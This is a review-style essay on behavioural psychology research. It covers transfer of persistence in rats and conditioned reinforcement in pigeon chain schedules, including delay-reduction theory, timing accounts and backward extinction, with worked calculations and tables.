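If animals learn persistence, it might carry over to another task. *Transfer of persistence from fixed-ratio barpress training to runway extinction* (McCuller, Wong and Amsel, 1976) tested this in 44 rats. The rats first ran down a runway for food on every trial. They then had 200 trials of bar pressing in a different box, with food after a fixed number of presses. This number was 10 for one group of 11 rats and rose gradually to 40, 80 or 120 for the other three groups of 11. Finally, the rats returned to the runway for 12 more rewarded runs and 32 unrewarded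 ones.

Running extinguished more slowly in the groups that had worked up to more presses. All four groups had received food on every run, including the 12 just before extinction, so the loss of food in the runway should have been equally easy for them to notice. The effect was significant for starting speed and total speed but not for the other segments of the runway. McCuller and his coauthors suggest that being taken from the home cage by the same experimenter might have become a signal for persistence.

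Conditioned reinforcement may also explain why persistence carries over. *Learned Industriousness* (Eisenberger, 1992) proposes that when hard work leads to reward, the sensation of effort gains reward value, which makes effort less unpleasant. On this account, the rats that had pressed 120 times for a pellet would have minded the unrewarded runs less.

Frustration explains Hilton's result less well. An animal is presumably relieved when an expected unpleasant event fails to happen, yet the warning cue still kept its effect longer after intermittent pairing. A simpler explanation is that intermittent pairing makes it harder for the animal to notice when pairing has stopped. Both mechanisms probably operate, since neither accounts well for all the results.

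### Lasting value or slow detection

A rat may work for an occasionally paired buzzer because it still expects food, as in the guidance reading, or because it has learned to keep pressing through failure. Neither explanation requires the buzzer to keep any value of its own. Both could account for the results of Klein's maze and Fox and King's bar test, because an animal that was slow to give up would make the same choices as one responding to a cue that had kept its value.

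If occasional pairing makes a particular cue durable, an animal trained with one always-paired cue and one occasionally paired cue should stop responding to the always-paired one first. Lowe and colleagues report that some experiments find this and others find the reverse. Kruse and Overmier found the predicted order in rats that had a different correct lever for each cue. Svartdal found the reverse in people who had to make the same kind of response to both cues. Persistence therefore can't depend only on how often each cue was paired with reward.

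Some evidence does suggest that occasional pairing makes the cue itself more attractive. *Motivation, attention, and uncertainty* (Heck, Quertemont and Anselme, 2026) reviews experiments in which rats respond more strongly to a cue that is followed by food unpredictably than to one that is always followed by food. This difference appears while food is still available, so it cannot come from the rats failing to notice extinction. It can also last after the uncertainty has ended. However, these experiments mostly measure approach to the cue, and an animal that approaches a cue may not learn a new response to obtain it.

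A more direct experiment would pair a buzzer with food every time for some rats and half the time for others. The experimenter would then sound the buzzer without food until both groups stopped checking the tray, before introducing a lever that produced the buzzer. If the half-paired group still pressed more, the buzzer's power to reinforce would seem to have outlasted the expectation of food. But tray visits are an imperfect measure of that expectation, because sign-trackers go to the cue instead of the tray even when they expect food.

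## Why responding fails in the early links of long chains

The cues in the last two sections came directly before food. In a chain schedule, only the last color does, so the earlier colors must get any strength they have from the colors that follow them. This does not always work well in long chains. Pigeons often stop pecking in the first link or two, even though they would reach food if they kept pecking. This limits how long a chain an experimenter can build by adding links at the front.

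These pauses delay food. In a chain of three one-minute fixed intervals, a bird that pecks promptly eats every three minutes. If it waits ten minutes before its first peck, it eats after twelve, because the key stays red and the other two links cannot start until the bird pecks.

### From two links to three

Much of the early evidence comes from Lewis Gollub's unpublished 1958 Harvard dissertation. *Observing Responses of Chain-Schedule Stimuli and Effects of d-Amphetamine and Morphine* (Slezak, 2010) reports that Gollub first trained pigeons on a tandem schedule of two one-minute fixed intervals. He then gave each interval its own signal, which turned the tandem into a chain. The birds came to peck more in the first minute of the chain than in the first minute of the tandem, as expected if the second signal's arrival reinforced pecking.

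Nichols (1986), in *Generalisation Gradients as a Measure of Stimulus Control in Two-Component Chained Schedules*, reports that pecking in the first link fell before it rose. One plausible reason is that the birds quickly learned that the first signal never came with food, while the second signal needed time to become a reinforcer. Earlier training also matters. Ferster and Skinner found that pecking at the first signal rose in the chain if that signal had previously accompanied extinction, and fell if pecking at it had previously produced food.

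In Gollub's longer chains, the birds paused for so long in the early links that they earned food far less often than the schedule allowed.

Kelleher and Fry found the same weakness in 1962 with only three links. They trained pigeons on a tandem schedule of three one-minute fixed intervals and then gave each interval its own signal. The signals reduced pecking in the first link, and the birds paused there for long periods, which they had not done under the tandem schedule.

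Distinct signals therefore helped responding in the first of two links but hurt it in the first of three. Both results make sense if adding signals has two opposite effects. Under the tandem schedule, the key is the same color in the first minute as in the last, when a peck produces grain. Some of the pecking that the grain strengthens should therefore spread to the first minute. Giving the first link its own color removes this benefit, but it also means that pecks in that link produce a new color. With two links, the new color comes just before grain, and its arrival may be reinforcing enough to make up for the loss. With three links, another whole link must pass after the new color appears before the key changes to the color that precedes grain.

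The tandem schedule is an imperfect control, however. Nichols cites a suggestion from Gollub's 1977 review that a tandem schedule may contain "time markers", which could partly substitute for a change in color. A pigeon might use its own pecking or the time since its last meal to tell roughly where it is in the sequence. If so, the comparison measures only what the colors add to these weaker cues, and the total effect of the pigeon knowing its place in the sequence could be larger.

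Kelleher and Fry also varied the order of the signals from one sequence to the next. The timing and number of color changes stayed the same, but a color no longer indicated how soon food would come. With continued training, the pigeons pecked at a roughly constant rate throughout. The long pauses therefore came from the fixed order, since neither three minutes without food nor the color changes were enough to produce them.

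This result has two possible explanations. One is that no color reliably means a long wait when the order varies. The other is that every color sometimes comes directly before food, so any color's arrival might reinforce pecking, much as brief stimuli paired with food can sustain even longer sequences.

### Fixed ratios and reversed signals

Pigeons pause on fixed-ratio schedules even though, unlike on fixed-interval schedules, every pause delays food. Thomas (1964) and Jwaideh (1973) compared chained and tandem fixed-ratio schedules and found longer pauses at the start of the sequence in the chains.

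Reversing the order of the signals can show how much responding depends on the particular colors. If blue, which used to come just before grain, now opens the chain and red closes it, a bird that still responds to the colors as it did before should start quickly and then stall at red, with grain only one link away. As the bird learns the new order, the pause should move back to the start. Signals seem to keep their old effects for a while. Nichols reports, again from Gollub's 1977 review, that moving the last link's signal to an earlier position can increase the pecking that produces it, but that such increases may be temporary.

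Response rate also depends on what each link requires. In chains made of equal fixed intervals or equal fixed ratios, pecking generally gets faster from link to link. But Ferster and Skinner produced very slow pecking right before food with a chain that required 95 pecks in its first link and, in its last, a peck after a pause of at least six seconds. A low rate in an early link is therefore good evidence of weakness only if the later links have the same kind of schedule.

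### Byrd's chains of three to eight links

Byrd's (1971) experiment with pigeons is the best evidence against the obvious explanation of the breakdown, which is that the early links are too far from food.

Byrd used chains of three to eight links, each a one-minute fixed interval. A signal recurred in alternate links instead of each link having its own color. Pecking was weak only in the first one or two links, whatever the length of the chain. When a link with weak pecking was no longer among the first, pecking in it recovered.

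A simple decline in strength with distance from food cannot explain why a weak link recovers when links are added at the front of a chain, because the added links do not bring the old ones closer to food. In a three-link chain, food comes three minutes after the start of the first link at the earliest. The sixth link of an eight-link chain is the same distance from food. If strength depended only on that distance, the two links should be equally weak, and the links before the sixth should be weak too. But the birds pecked steadily in the sixth link, and also in links five or six minutes from food.

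The discounting rule from the first section has the same problem, because it gives the color third from food the same value in a short chain as in a long one, however steep the discount.

Byrd's chains, however, repeated colors. A color that appears seven minutes before food and again one minute before food is paired directly with food the second time. The value it gains from that pairing could spread to its earlier appearances and support pecking in the middle of the chain. Responding may therefore hold up better in Byrd's chains than in chains where every link has its own color, and the results do not show that a pigeon would work steadily through eight different colors.

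Repeating a color does, however, help explain the weak responding at the start of the chain. If the same color appeared in a weak early link and a strong later one, the color alone can't have caused the weakness. The bird must also have been responding to something else that distinguished the start of the chain, and the obvious candidate is that it had just eaten.

Distance to food does affect responding in a link that stays at the start of the chain. Nichols describes a 1962 experiment by Findley in which three rats worked through two-link chains of variable intervals. The first link always averaged four minutes, while the average for the second ranged from half a minute to eight minutes. The rats responded more slowly in the first link as the second got longer, and their rate dropped most steeply among the shorter values. Together with Byrd's results, this suggests that responding depends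 on how far away food is relative to the wait in the whole sequence.

### Delay reduction

According to Edmund Fantino's delay-reduction theory, first published in 1969, a signal's strength as a reinforcer depends on how much its arrival shortens the expected wait for food. A signal that food is a minute away should be a strong reinforcer if a bird would otherwise expect to wait ten minutes, and a weak one if it would expect to wait 70 seconds.

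Fantino developed the theory for a choice procedure called concurrent chains. A pigeon has two lit keys, each with its own variable-interval schedule. Pecks on the left key occasionally start the left terminal link, in which that key changes color, the other key goes dark, and further pecking brings food. Pecks on the right key do the same for the right terminal link. After food, the bird chooses again. The proportion of pecks on each key in the initial links measures how much the bird prefers the terminal link on that side.

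The formula for the proportion of pecks on the left key is

(T − tL) / [(T − tL) + (T − tR)].

T is the average time to food from the start of the initial links, and tL and tR are the average times to food from the start of the left and right terminal links. T − tL is therefore the reduction in waiting time that the left terminal link brings.

Suppose the left terminal link averages 30 seconds and the right one 90 seconds, and both initial links are variable-interval 60-second schedules. Because the two initial links run at the same time, the bird enters a terminal link after about 30 seconds. If it enters the two terminal links equally often, it then waits another 60 seconds on average, so T is 30 + 60 = 90 seconds. Lengthening both initial links to 600 seconds raises the average wait to enter a terminal link to 300 seconds and T to 360 seconds.

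| Initial links | T | T − tL | T − tR | Predicted proportion of pecks on the left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two VI 60-second | 90 | 60 | 0 | 60 / 60 = 1.0 |
| Two VI 600-second | 360 | 330 | 270 | 330 / 600 = 0.55 |

With the short initial links, entering the right terminal link still leaves 90 seconds to wait, no better than the average at the start, so the bird should peck only on the left. With the long ones, either terminal link is a big improvement, and the bird should have only a slight preference. (If tR were greater than T, the right link would make the expected wait longer, and the theory again predicts pecking only on the left.)

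If each terminal link had a fixed value, preference would not change in this way. For example, if value were proportional to 1 divided by the wait, the bird should make 90 / (30 + 90) = 75 percent of its pecks on the left in both cases. Fantino found that preferences become less extreme as the initial links get longer, which is strong evidence that a signal's value depends on its context.

The formula predicts choice between two keys, so applying it to pecking in a single chain requires assuming what the bird compares each signal with. Slezak assumes it is the average delay to food across the whole sequence. In a chain of three one-minute links, the signals mean that food is three, two and one minutes away, an average of two minutes. Only the last signal is better than this average. Pecks in the first link produce the second signal, which just equals the average, and this would explain why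 pecking there is weak.

For a chain of eight one-minute links, the same calculation gives an average of 4.5 minutes. The second, third and fourth signals all mean a longer wait than that, so their arrival should not reinforce pecking, and responding should be weak in the first three links. Byrd found weakness in only one or two, so the prediction is close but slightly too high. The comparison is rough because Byrd repeated signals, while the calculation assumes that each link has its own. Longer chains would be a better test. With twelve links, the theory predicts weak responding in the first five, whereas an effect tied to the start of the chain should still weaken only one or two.

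Findley's results with rats show that the size of the reduction can't be measured in minutes alone. Responding fell as the second link got longer, even though its arrival always cut the expected wait by four minutes, the average length of the first link. As a share of the total wait, the reduction fell from 89 percent (4 minutes out of 4.5) to 33 percent (4 out of 12).

### Lost value, distant food and the last meal

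Delay reduction describes when a signal is strong, but responding in long chains could break down for several reasons. The signals might lose value at each step back from food. The first signal might suppress pecking because it means food is far off. Or the birds might be timing a pause from their last meal, and the pause might get longer as meals become less frequent.

Loss of value explains why pecking usually gets faster from link to link, and it fits Findley's result. It explains Byrd's result poorly unless value depends on the whole sequence, as in delay reduction. It also doesn't easily explain why a three-link chain did worse than its tandem control. Even a very weak reinforcer should slightly increase pecking in the first link, so some other effect of the signals must have reduced it. The chain could lack the benefit that the tandem schedule gets from showing the same color at the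 start as at food, or a signal that rules out food for the time being could actively suppress pecking.

Pigeons appear to dislike the first signal. In another experiment from 1962, Findley let pigeons stay in the terminal link of a two-link chain as long as they pecked at least once every six seconds, and all of them did. This is weak evidence, since the terminal link was a fixed ratio and birds usually peck quickly on those. In 1966 Thomas improved the test by putting the avoidance response on a separate key, where pecks postponed the return to the initial link. All the birds learned to use it. But they may have been trying to stay close to food, which is hard to tell apart from avoiding the first signal.

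Slezak saw a more direct sign of dislike while developing a procedure in which food arrived without any pecking and a peck on a separate key only showed which link was in effect. When the peck produced the signal farthest from food, some pigeons turned away from the key and flapped their wings. Since food required no pecking, they could not have been reacting to the work ahead, although this was an informal observation of birds outside the main experiment.

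Choice experiments also suggest that the signal at the start of a chain is a drawback. Nichols cites work by Duncan and Fantino (1972) and by Leung (1985) in which pigeons preferred a simple schedule to one divided into signaled links. If the signals were only reinforcers, a chain should be at least as attractive as a simple schedule with the same total wait, because it contains an extra reinforcer. The preference also conflicts with the delay-reduction formula, which predicts equal pecking on the two keys when tL and tR are equal. The pigeons' preference could arise because the chain's first signal makes it plain how far off food is.

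Timing from the last meal would explain why the weak responding stays at the start of the chain. Pigeons wait after eating before they begin to peck, and *Dynamics of waiting in pigeons* tested the idea that this wait is proportional to the time between the last two meals. In its experiments, a bird's first peck after food started a delay that ended with the next food delivery, so waiting only postponed the meal. In one experiment, the time between meals rose and fell in regular waves with some random variation. The birds' waits followed these changes and were also affected by intervals before the most recent one.

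In a chain, waits of this kind can make later waits longer. Suppose a pigeon waits for half of the last interval between meals, in a chain of eight one-minute links. If the last interval was eight minutes, it waits four, including the one minute the first link would have taken anyway. The remaining links take seven more minutes, so the next meal comes after eleven. The bird then waits 5.5 minutes, and the following meal comes after 12.5. The interval levels off at 14 minutes, half of which the bird spends waiting in the first link. With three links, the interval levels off at four minutes, with a wait of two. Each interval is at most slightly longer than the one before, but the bird ends up eating far less often than it could.

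Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because a tandem schedule starts out with the same time between meals as the matching chain but produces shorter pauses. Kelleher and Fry's pigeons also stopped pausing when the order of the signals varied, even though the minimum time to food stayed the same. A wait that ends with the first peck should weaken responding only in the first link, but Byrd sometimes found weak responding in the second link as well.

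Birds also time their pecking from the signals. Behaviorist Book Club's *A functional analysis of chained fixed-interval schedule performance* describes Davison's 1974 experiment with two-link chains of fixed intervals. The pause in each link increased mostly linearly with the length of that link's interval. If the birds had timed only from their last meal, the pause in the second link would not have depended on that link's own interval in this way. Pauses were longer in the first link than in the second, which could be because the first signal was further from food, because the bird had just eaten, or both.

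Responding most likely fails in the early links because of the combined effect of the recent meal and the first signal. The bird has just eaten, the signal reliably means that no more food is coming soon, and the next signal is only a small improvement. In the middle of Byrd's chains, the bird had not just eaten and a repeated color did not reliably mean a long wait, so pecking could continue at distances from food where it had failed in a shorter chain. The results do not show whether the arrival of the next signal reinforced that pecking or only indicated that food was getting closer.

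## Whether the stimuli in a chain reinforce at all

A pigeon that pecks steadily at red, in a chain of red, green and blue, could be doing so for several reasons:

- The arrival of green may reinforce the pecks that produce it.
- Red may indicate how long the wait for grain will be, and the bird may peck at a rate that suits the wait. On this view grain is the only reinforcer, and it acts after a delay.
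- Red may provoke pecking directly. Pigeons peck at lights that precede food even when pecking achieves nothing.

Comparing a chain with its tandem control shows only the net result of all three effects. Suppose a bird pecks 40 times a minute in the first link of a tandem schedule. If the arrival of green adds 15 pecks a minute and the other two effects, both due to red's separation from grain, remove 25, the bird will peck 30 times a minute in the chain. The rate drops even though green reinforces pecking.

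So the long pauses that Kelleher and Fry found in three-link chains do not show that the signals fail to reinforce. A rise in first-link pecking, like the one Gollub found with two links, is more informative, since the other two effects should normally lower it. Even then, as Slezak points out, the peck that produces the next signal is also a necessary step toward food, so delayed food could be reinforcing that peck.

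### Timing and provoked pecking

The psychologists John Staddon and Daniel Cerutti hold that the signals in a chain don't reinforce. *Operant conditioning*, their 2003 review of research on timing and choice, discusses simple chains of intervals as a problem in timing. According to Slezak, their position is that each signal controls pecking only by indicating the delay to food.

Animals do use signals in this way. Staddon's textbook chapter *Memory and Temporal Control* describes an experiment by Church in which rats learned that one signal accompanied a 30-second fixed interval and another a 60-second one. In test sessions, Church switched from the 30-second signal to the 60-second signal partway through an interval. The rats then responded at the same rate as if the 60-second signal had been on from the start. They seemed to use a single clock that started at the last food delivery, with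 the signal determining only what they expected at each moment.

This idea can explain much of the behavior in a chain. Red signals a three-minute wait for food and blue a one-minute wait, so the bird should take longer to start pecking after red appears than after blue, and its pecking should speed up as food approaches, even if no color reinforces anything. According to Staddon's chapter, an event also comes to suppress responding when it reliably signals a period without food, which fits the poor performance in early links.

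Dougherty and Lewis (1991) tested for provoked pecking with an omission procedure. Their pigeons worked on two-link chains of fixed intervals, and in the omission condition any peck during the first link ended the trial without the second link or grain. The pigeons still pecked in more than 70% of the first links, compared with more than 90% under the ordinary chain. Neither the second link's signal nor food could have been reinforcing the pecks in the omission condition, because those pecks prevented both.

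The 70% figure may overstate the effect, because one peck is enough to count. *Negative automaintenance omission training is effective* (2006) used omission with a simple food signal instead of a chain, and found that it reduced pecking to an average of 1.3 pecks a minute, a very low rate for a pigeon. A bird pecking at random at that rate would still peck at least once in about 73% of one-minute intervals. Dougherty and Lewis used several interval lengths, so this is only a rough comparison, but the two results may well reflect a similar, weak tendency to peck. Some pecking in the early links of ordinary chains is probably provoked, but the omission experiment gives little reason to think that most of it is.

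### Choosing between signaled and unsignaled waits

If each new color is a reinforcer, one might expect pigeons to prefer a wait with color changes to an equal wait without them. Experimenters can offer this choice in concurrent chains, where the terminal link is a chained schedule on one key and a tandem or simple schedule on the other.

Schneider (1972), in *Choice between two-component chained and tandem schedules*, found no preference for the chained schedule and concluded that delayed food, not conditioned reinforcement, maintains pecking in the initial links. But the pigeons in Duncan and Fantino's *The Psychological Distance to Reward* (1972) preferred a simple schedule to a chained one. Alessandri, Stolarz-Fantino and Fantino (2011), in *Psychological distance to reward*, report that Leung had found that people also preferred an undivided wait and overestimated the length of a divided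 one.

Most value accounts do not claim that an animal adds up the reinforcers in a schedule, which is the idea these preferences challenge. Under the learning rule from the first section, green gains value because blue follows it, and blue gains value because grain follows it, so the same grain is not counted twice. The rule can even produce a preference for the tandem schedule. Suppose each light takes on half the value of the next. In a chain of two links, the closing color settles at 1 and the opening color at 0.5. A tandem schedule has one color throughout. The value of that color moves toward half its current level at the halfway point and toward 1 when grain arrives, so it settles at about 0.67. A bird choosing between the two opening colors should therefore pick the tandem schedule.

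Alessandri and colleagues tested essentially this explanation with 120 students, who chose between two 30-second waits for a one-second look at a picture they liked. On one side the color of a circle stayed the same throughout. On the other side it changed in one of several ways, with 20 students in each condition:

| Color changes on the divided side | Choices of the divided side |
|---|---|
| New color after 15 seconds, staying until the picture | 41% |
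| New color after 24 seconds, staying until the picture | 60% |
| New color after 24 seconds for 4 seconds, then the opening color again until the picture | 66% |
| New color after 24 seconds for 4 seconds, then yellow until the picture | 49% |

The last two conditions differ only in the final two seconds. Students tended to choose the divided wait when the opening color returned just before the picture, but had no preference when yellow appeared instead. This is the expected result if the drawback of a chain is its opening signal, which is normally never present at reward. However, the difference was barely significant, and the usual preference for the undivided wait was not significant in this experiment. A brief view of a painting is also a much weaker reward than grain is for a hungry pigeon.

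More broadly, a failure to prefer chains is weak evidence against reinforcement inside them. *The effect of conditioned reinforcement rate on choice* (2007), a review of concurrent-chains experiments, concludes that adding conditioned reinforcers to a terminal link raises responding within that link but does not make animals prefer it. If anything, they prefer the other link. According to the review, this is unsurprising because the extra signals bring food no closer. A signal can evidently strengthen the pecks just before it without making the whole schedule more attractive.

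### Making the next signal depend on pecking

A more direct test keeps the signals and their timing the same and changes only whether pecking produces them. Catania, Yohalem and Silverman (1980), in *Contingency and Stimulus Change in Chained Schedules of Reinforcement*, did this with three-stage sequences that ended in food. They compared the chain with a multiple schedule, in which the colors changed in the same order but pecks in the first two stages had no effect. They then repeated the comparison with a single unchanging color, using tandem and mixed schedules.

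| Arrangement | Does each stage have its own color? | Do pecks in the first two stages move the sequence on? |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | Yes | Yes |
| Multiple | Yes | No |
| Tandem | No | Yes |
| Mixed | No | No |

In the middle stage, the pigeons pecked faster in the chain than in the multiple schedule. The middle color signaled about the same wait for food in both, so neither timing nor provoked pecking easily explains the difference. The chain also required pecks for food, but the same requirement in the tandem schedule made no such difference compared with the mixed schedule. Pecking seems to have risen only when it produced a new color.

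Catania and colleagues conclude that this settles whether the signals reinforce, and that the remaining disagreement is over which procedures justify calling the reinforcement "conditioned". But birds in the tandem and mixed schedules saw the food color all the time and may have pecked steadily for that reason, which would make any effect of the requirement hard to detect. The result also does not show that the second color, one link further back, reinforces anything, because pecks in the middle stage produced the last color, which comes directly before food.

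Royalty, Williams and Fantino (1987), in *Effects of Delayed Conditioned Reinforcement in Chain Schedules*, dealt with both gaps by putting a short delay between the peck and the next signal. Their pigeons worked on a chain of three variable-interval links, each averaging 33 seconds. In one condition, the color changed three seconds after the peck that completed the first link instead of immediately, and nothing marked the delay. In another, the delay followed the second link.

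The delay after the first link reduced pecking in that link by an average of 77%, with no systematic change in the other two. The delay after the second link reduced pecking in that link by 59%, and again the other links hardly changed. Pecking fell even though the bird could go on pecking during the delay, so that its last peck often came less than three seconds before the new color.

Adding the delay did not make food come later. Slezak reports that Royalty and colleagues shortened the intervals to 30 seconds when they added the delay, to keep the rate of food about the same. In the original chain, a peck that completed the first link led to food after two more links, or 66 seconds on average. With the delay, it led to food after 3 + 30 + 30 = 63 seconds. For a peck that completed the second link, the average was 33 seconds in both cases. If delayed food had been maintaining these pecks,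 they should not have declined.

The idea that the colors simply provoked pecking does not explain the drop either, because each color still came at the same place in the sequence and signaled food as well as before. A general disruption should have reduced pecking in every link, but pecking fell only in the link where the time between the peck and the next color changed. The drop was about as large as the one caused by delaying food itself by a few seconds in a simple variable-interval schedule. This is the best evidence that a signal two links from food can reinforce pecking.

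Prompt delivery of the next signal may make an animal respond faster without making the responding any harder to disrupt. Bell and Gomez (2008), in *Effect of unsignaled delays between stimuli in a chain schedule on responding*, compared two chains, one of which had a five-second unsignaled delay before its terminal link. They then disrupted responding, once by stopping food and once by giving free food between the chains. The delay had lowered the response rate, but responding in the initial link, relative to its baseline, persisted equally well in both chains.

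An observing response is a separate response that lets the animal see the signals but has no effect on food. Slezak's four pigeons kept pecking a separate key that showed them the current link's color, even though these pecks never brought food or made it come sooner. The birds did not start observing under the original procedure, however, so Slezak had to begin with much longer displays of the colors and shorten them gradually.

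Slezak also gives figures from a 1966 experiment by Hendry and Dillow, in which pigeons could peck to briefly see the signals of a chain of three one-minute intervals. When each of these observing pecks showed the signal for a tenth of a second, the birds made 6.9 a minute in the first link, 19.5 in the second and 9.6 in the third. The rate probably fell in the third link because the birds were then busy pecking the food key. The observing pecks in the first link do not mean that the first signal was reinforcing, because a bird can't know which signal it will get until it pecks, and an occasional glimpse of a later one could be enough to keep it checking.

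### An informative middle signal

Bell and Williams (2013), in *Conditioned reinforcement in chain schedules when time to reinforcement is held constant*, instead kept the initial link unchanged and varied how much information the next signal gave about food.

Bell and Williams trained four pigeons on two three-link chains, presented at different times. The chains had the same initial and terminal signals and differed only in their middle signals, called green and yellow here. At first each chain ended in food half the time, so green and yellow signalled the same chance of food. Bell and Williams then made the green chain always end in food and the yellow chain never do so.

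| Signal | Chance of food at first | Chance of food after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Initial, same in both chains | 50% | 50% |
| Green, middle of one chain | 50% | 100% |
| Yellow, middle of the other | 50% | 0% |
| Terminal, same in both chains | 50% | 100% after green, 0% after yellow |

The birds came to peck more at green than at yellow. They also pecked more at the terminal signal after green than after yellow, although it looked the same, so something from the middle link must have still affected their pecking.

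The initial link matters most. A bird there had no way of knowing which chain it was in, and the chance of food was 50% throughout. The time to food, when food came, had not changed either. Yet pecking in the initial link rose significantly after the change. In three of the four birds it became faster than in the terminal link, the reverse of the usual pattern. (A terminal-link rate that includes chains without food will be low for that reason alone, so the rise from baseline is the stronger part of the finding.)

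A pure timing account offers no obvious explanation for this result. On that account, pecking at the initial signal depends on the delay to food that the signal indicates, and that delay was the same in both phases. Only what followed the initial link changed. In the first phase, completing the link led to a signal that left the bird as uncertain as before, while in the second it led half the time to a signal that guaranteed food.

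The result is a problem for simple value accounts too. Under the learning rule from the first section, green and yellow are each worth 0.5 before the change. Afterward green is worth 1 and yellow 0, and since they are equally likely, the average is still 0.5. The initial link should therefore be no stronger than before.

Delay reduction has the same problem unless a signal of a longer wait for food counts for less than a signal of a shorter one. Suppose each link lasts 30 seconds and a new chain starts as soon as the last one ends. Since only half of the 90-second chains bring food, the expected wait at the start of a chain is 180 seconds. An uninformative middle signal cuts this to 150 seconds, a reduction of 30. After the change, green cuts the wait from 180 seconds to 60, a reduction of 120, while yellow raises it to 240, an increase of 60. The average is again a reduction of 30. But if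 yellow neither reinforces nor punishes the pecks that produce it, the average is (120 + 0) / 2 = 60, twice the earlier figure, so pecking in the initial link should rise, as it did.

Bell and Williams attribute the high initial-link rates to the reinforcing power of the middle signal and consider no other explanation possible, which seems slightly too strong. The initial signal now came before green half the time, and green had become an excellent sign of food. Pairing with green could have made the initial signal provoke more pecking even if green's arrival reinforced nothing. Royalty's delay experiment is harder to explain this way because it left the pairings between signals intact. The two experiments are therefore most convincing together, since Royalty's counts against provoked pecking and Bell and Williams's counts against pure timing.

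### Reinforcing pauses

In all these experiments, reinforcement by the next signal would make pecking faster, but excitement or provoked pecking could do the same. In *IRT‐Stimulus Contingencies in Chained Schedules*, Bejarano and Hackenberg (2007) designed a procedure in which this reinforcement would make pecking slower.

In one condition, the longer a pigeon had paused before a peck, the more likely that peck was to bring the next signal, a new color. If signals reinforce, the birds should learn to pause longer. In the comparison condition, the chance of a new signal depended on the pause four before the most recent one. If a bird pauses for six seconds and then pecks five times quickly, the first peck is the most likely to change the color in the first condition. In the comparison condition, the long pause instead raises the chance that the fifth peck changes the color. The bird is pecking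 fast by then, so the new color is more likely to reinforce fast pecking. Links lasted equally long on average in both conditions, which kept the average delay to food the same.

Pauses were longer in the first condition for both two-link and four-link chains. Delayed food is unlikely to be the cause, because a difference of four pecks should matter little when food is still several links away. Provoked pecking would, if anything, have shortened the pauses. The next signal evidently reinforced the particular pause that came before it.

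In the four-link chains, Bejarano and Hackenberg found that pauses lengthened most in the first link, less in the second and least in the third. If signals get their power from food through a series of pairings, the order should be reversed, because the last signal should be the strongest and the pauses that produce it should lengthen most.

The pigeons may have been working partly to get rid of the current signal. They seem to dislike the first signal most, so its removal should be the most reinforcing. Alternatively, signals close to food may provoke so much pecking that a bird has trouble pausing even when pausing is reinforced. In that case the later signals could still be the stronger reinforcers, and the length of the pauses would be a poor measure of their strength.

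### The accounts that remain possible

Timing and provoked pecking probably both contribute to behavior in chains, but neither can be the whole explanation. A mixed account is more plausible, and *Conditioned Reinforcement Dynamics in 3-Link Chained Schedules* supports one with evidence from learning instead of response rates. Rats chose between two options, only one of which led to food at the end of a three-link chain. The correct option kept switching, so the rats had to relearn it. They learned fastest when the signals in both the middle and terminal links differed according to their choice, slowest when neither did, and at an intermediate speed when only the middle signals differed. The study concludes that a signal's effect depends partly on the time to food and partly on the time to the next conditioned reinforcer.

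The source of the signals' reinforcing effect is less clear. The idea that value passes back from food one signal at a time does not explain the order of Bejarano and Hackenberg's pauses. It also does not explain a result in *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* (1995), where extinguishing one terminal signal did not specifically weaken the initial link that led to it. Delay reduction remains possible, at least if signals of a longer wait do not cancel the effect of signals of a shorter one. Escape from the current signal is also possible and could operate alongside either of the other two.

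The main dispute, between acquired value and guidance, also remains open. The strictest guidance account, in which only food reinforces, has difficulty explaining the effects of Royalty's delays. But a pigeon that sought green only as a step toward grain might also peck less when a delay made it harder to tell that its pecks were producing green, and might peck more when the next signal could mean that grain was certain.

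## How extinction spreads through a chain

If value passes back from grain to blue, from blue to green and from green to red, then stopping the grain should remove that value in the same order. Pecks at blue lose their reinforcer at once. Pecks at green still produce blue, which keeps some value until the bird has seen it several times without grain. Pecks at red still produce green, which loses value only after blue does. Pecking should therefore fade first in blue, then in green and finally in red, a pattern known as backward extinction.

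The learning rule from the first section predicts the size of the lag. Suppose all three colors have reached a value of 1 and α is 0.5. The table gives the value of whatever the pecks at each color produce, after each run through the chain without grain.

| Runs without grain | Pecks at blue (produce nothing) | Pecks at green (produce blue) | Pecks at red (produce green) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
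| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.188 |

Actual pecking would lag behind these figures, because a bird has to peck at blue a few times without reinforcement before it stops. The order should still be the same.

The guidance reading does not predict this order. If the bird pecks at every color to get grain, then all three links should weaken at about the same time once it learns that there is no grain. Red could even weaken first, since the bird already pecks least there. A bird that stops pecking at red also never reaches green or blue, so in an ordinary chain the later signals may rarely appear without food.

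### Extinguishing the last signal separately

Williams, Ploog and Bell avoided part of this problem in *Stimulus devaluation and extinction of chain schedule performance* by weakening the terminal signal before they extinguished the chain. Their pigeons first learned two three-link chains, which alternated. The experimenters then presented the two terminal signals on their own. Pecks at one still brought food, while pecks at the other brought nothing. The birds then went back to the complete chains, with no food at the end of either. If value passes back along a chain, the chain with the weakened terminal signal should have extinguished faster.

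The initial links of the two chains did not differ in either of two experiments. The middle links did not differ in the first session either. A difference developed between them as extinction continued, but only when the terminal signals still appeared, not when the chains ended after the middle link.

The middle-link result suggests that the birds were using a cached value, a stored estimate of a cue's worth that doesn't require recalling what the cue leads to. They had learned that one terminal signal no longer brought food, but they had never pecked at the middle signal and then met that weakened terminal signal. A bird that thought ahead to the end of the chain should have pecked less at the middle signal from the start, but these birds apparently had to go through the sequence first. This is a problem for the strongest form of the guidance reading.

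Pecking in the initial link is harder to explain on the value reading. Under the learning rule, the middle signal should lose value faster in the chain with the weakened terminal signal. If that terminal signal starts at 0 and all the others start at 1, the gap between the two middle signals grows to half their original value when α is 0.5, and to more than a third however low α is. Pecks in the initial link produce the middle signal, so the rate of those pecks should also have differed between the chains. A steep discount at each link would shrink the gap, perhaps making it too small to detect.

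Williams, Ploog and Bell did find backward extinction in one case, when they omitted the terminal link. Pecking then declined faster in the middle link than in the initial link. This is expected if the signals have value of their own, because pecks in the middle link no longer produced any signal, while pecks in the initial link still produced the middle link's signal. But the omission also came right after the pecks in the middle link, so the birds may only have learned where the sequence now broke off. That would weaken the nearest pecks first even if the signals had no value of their own.

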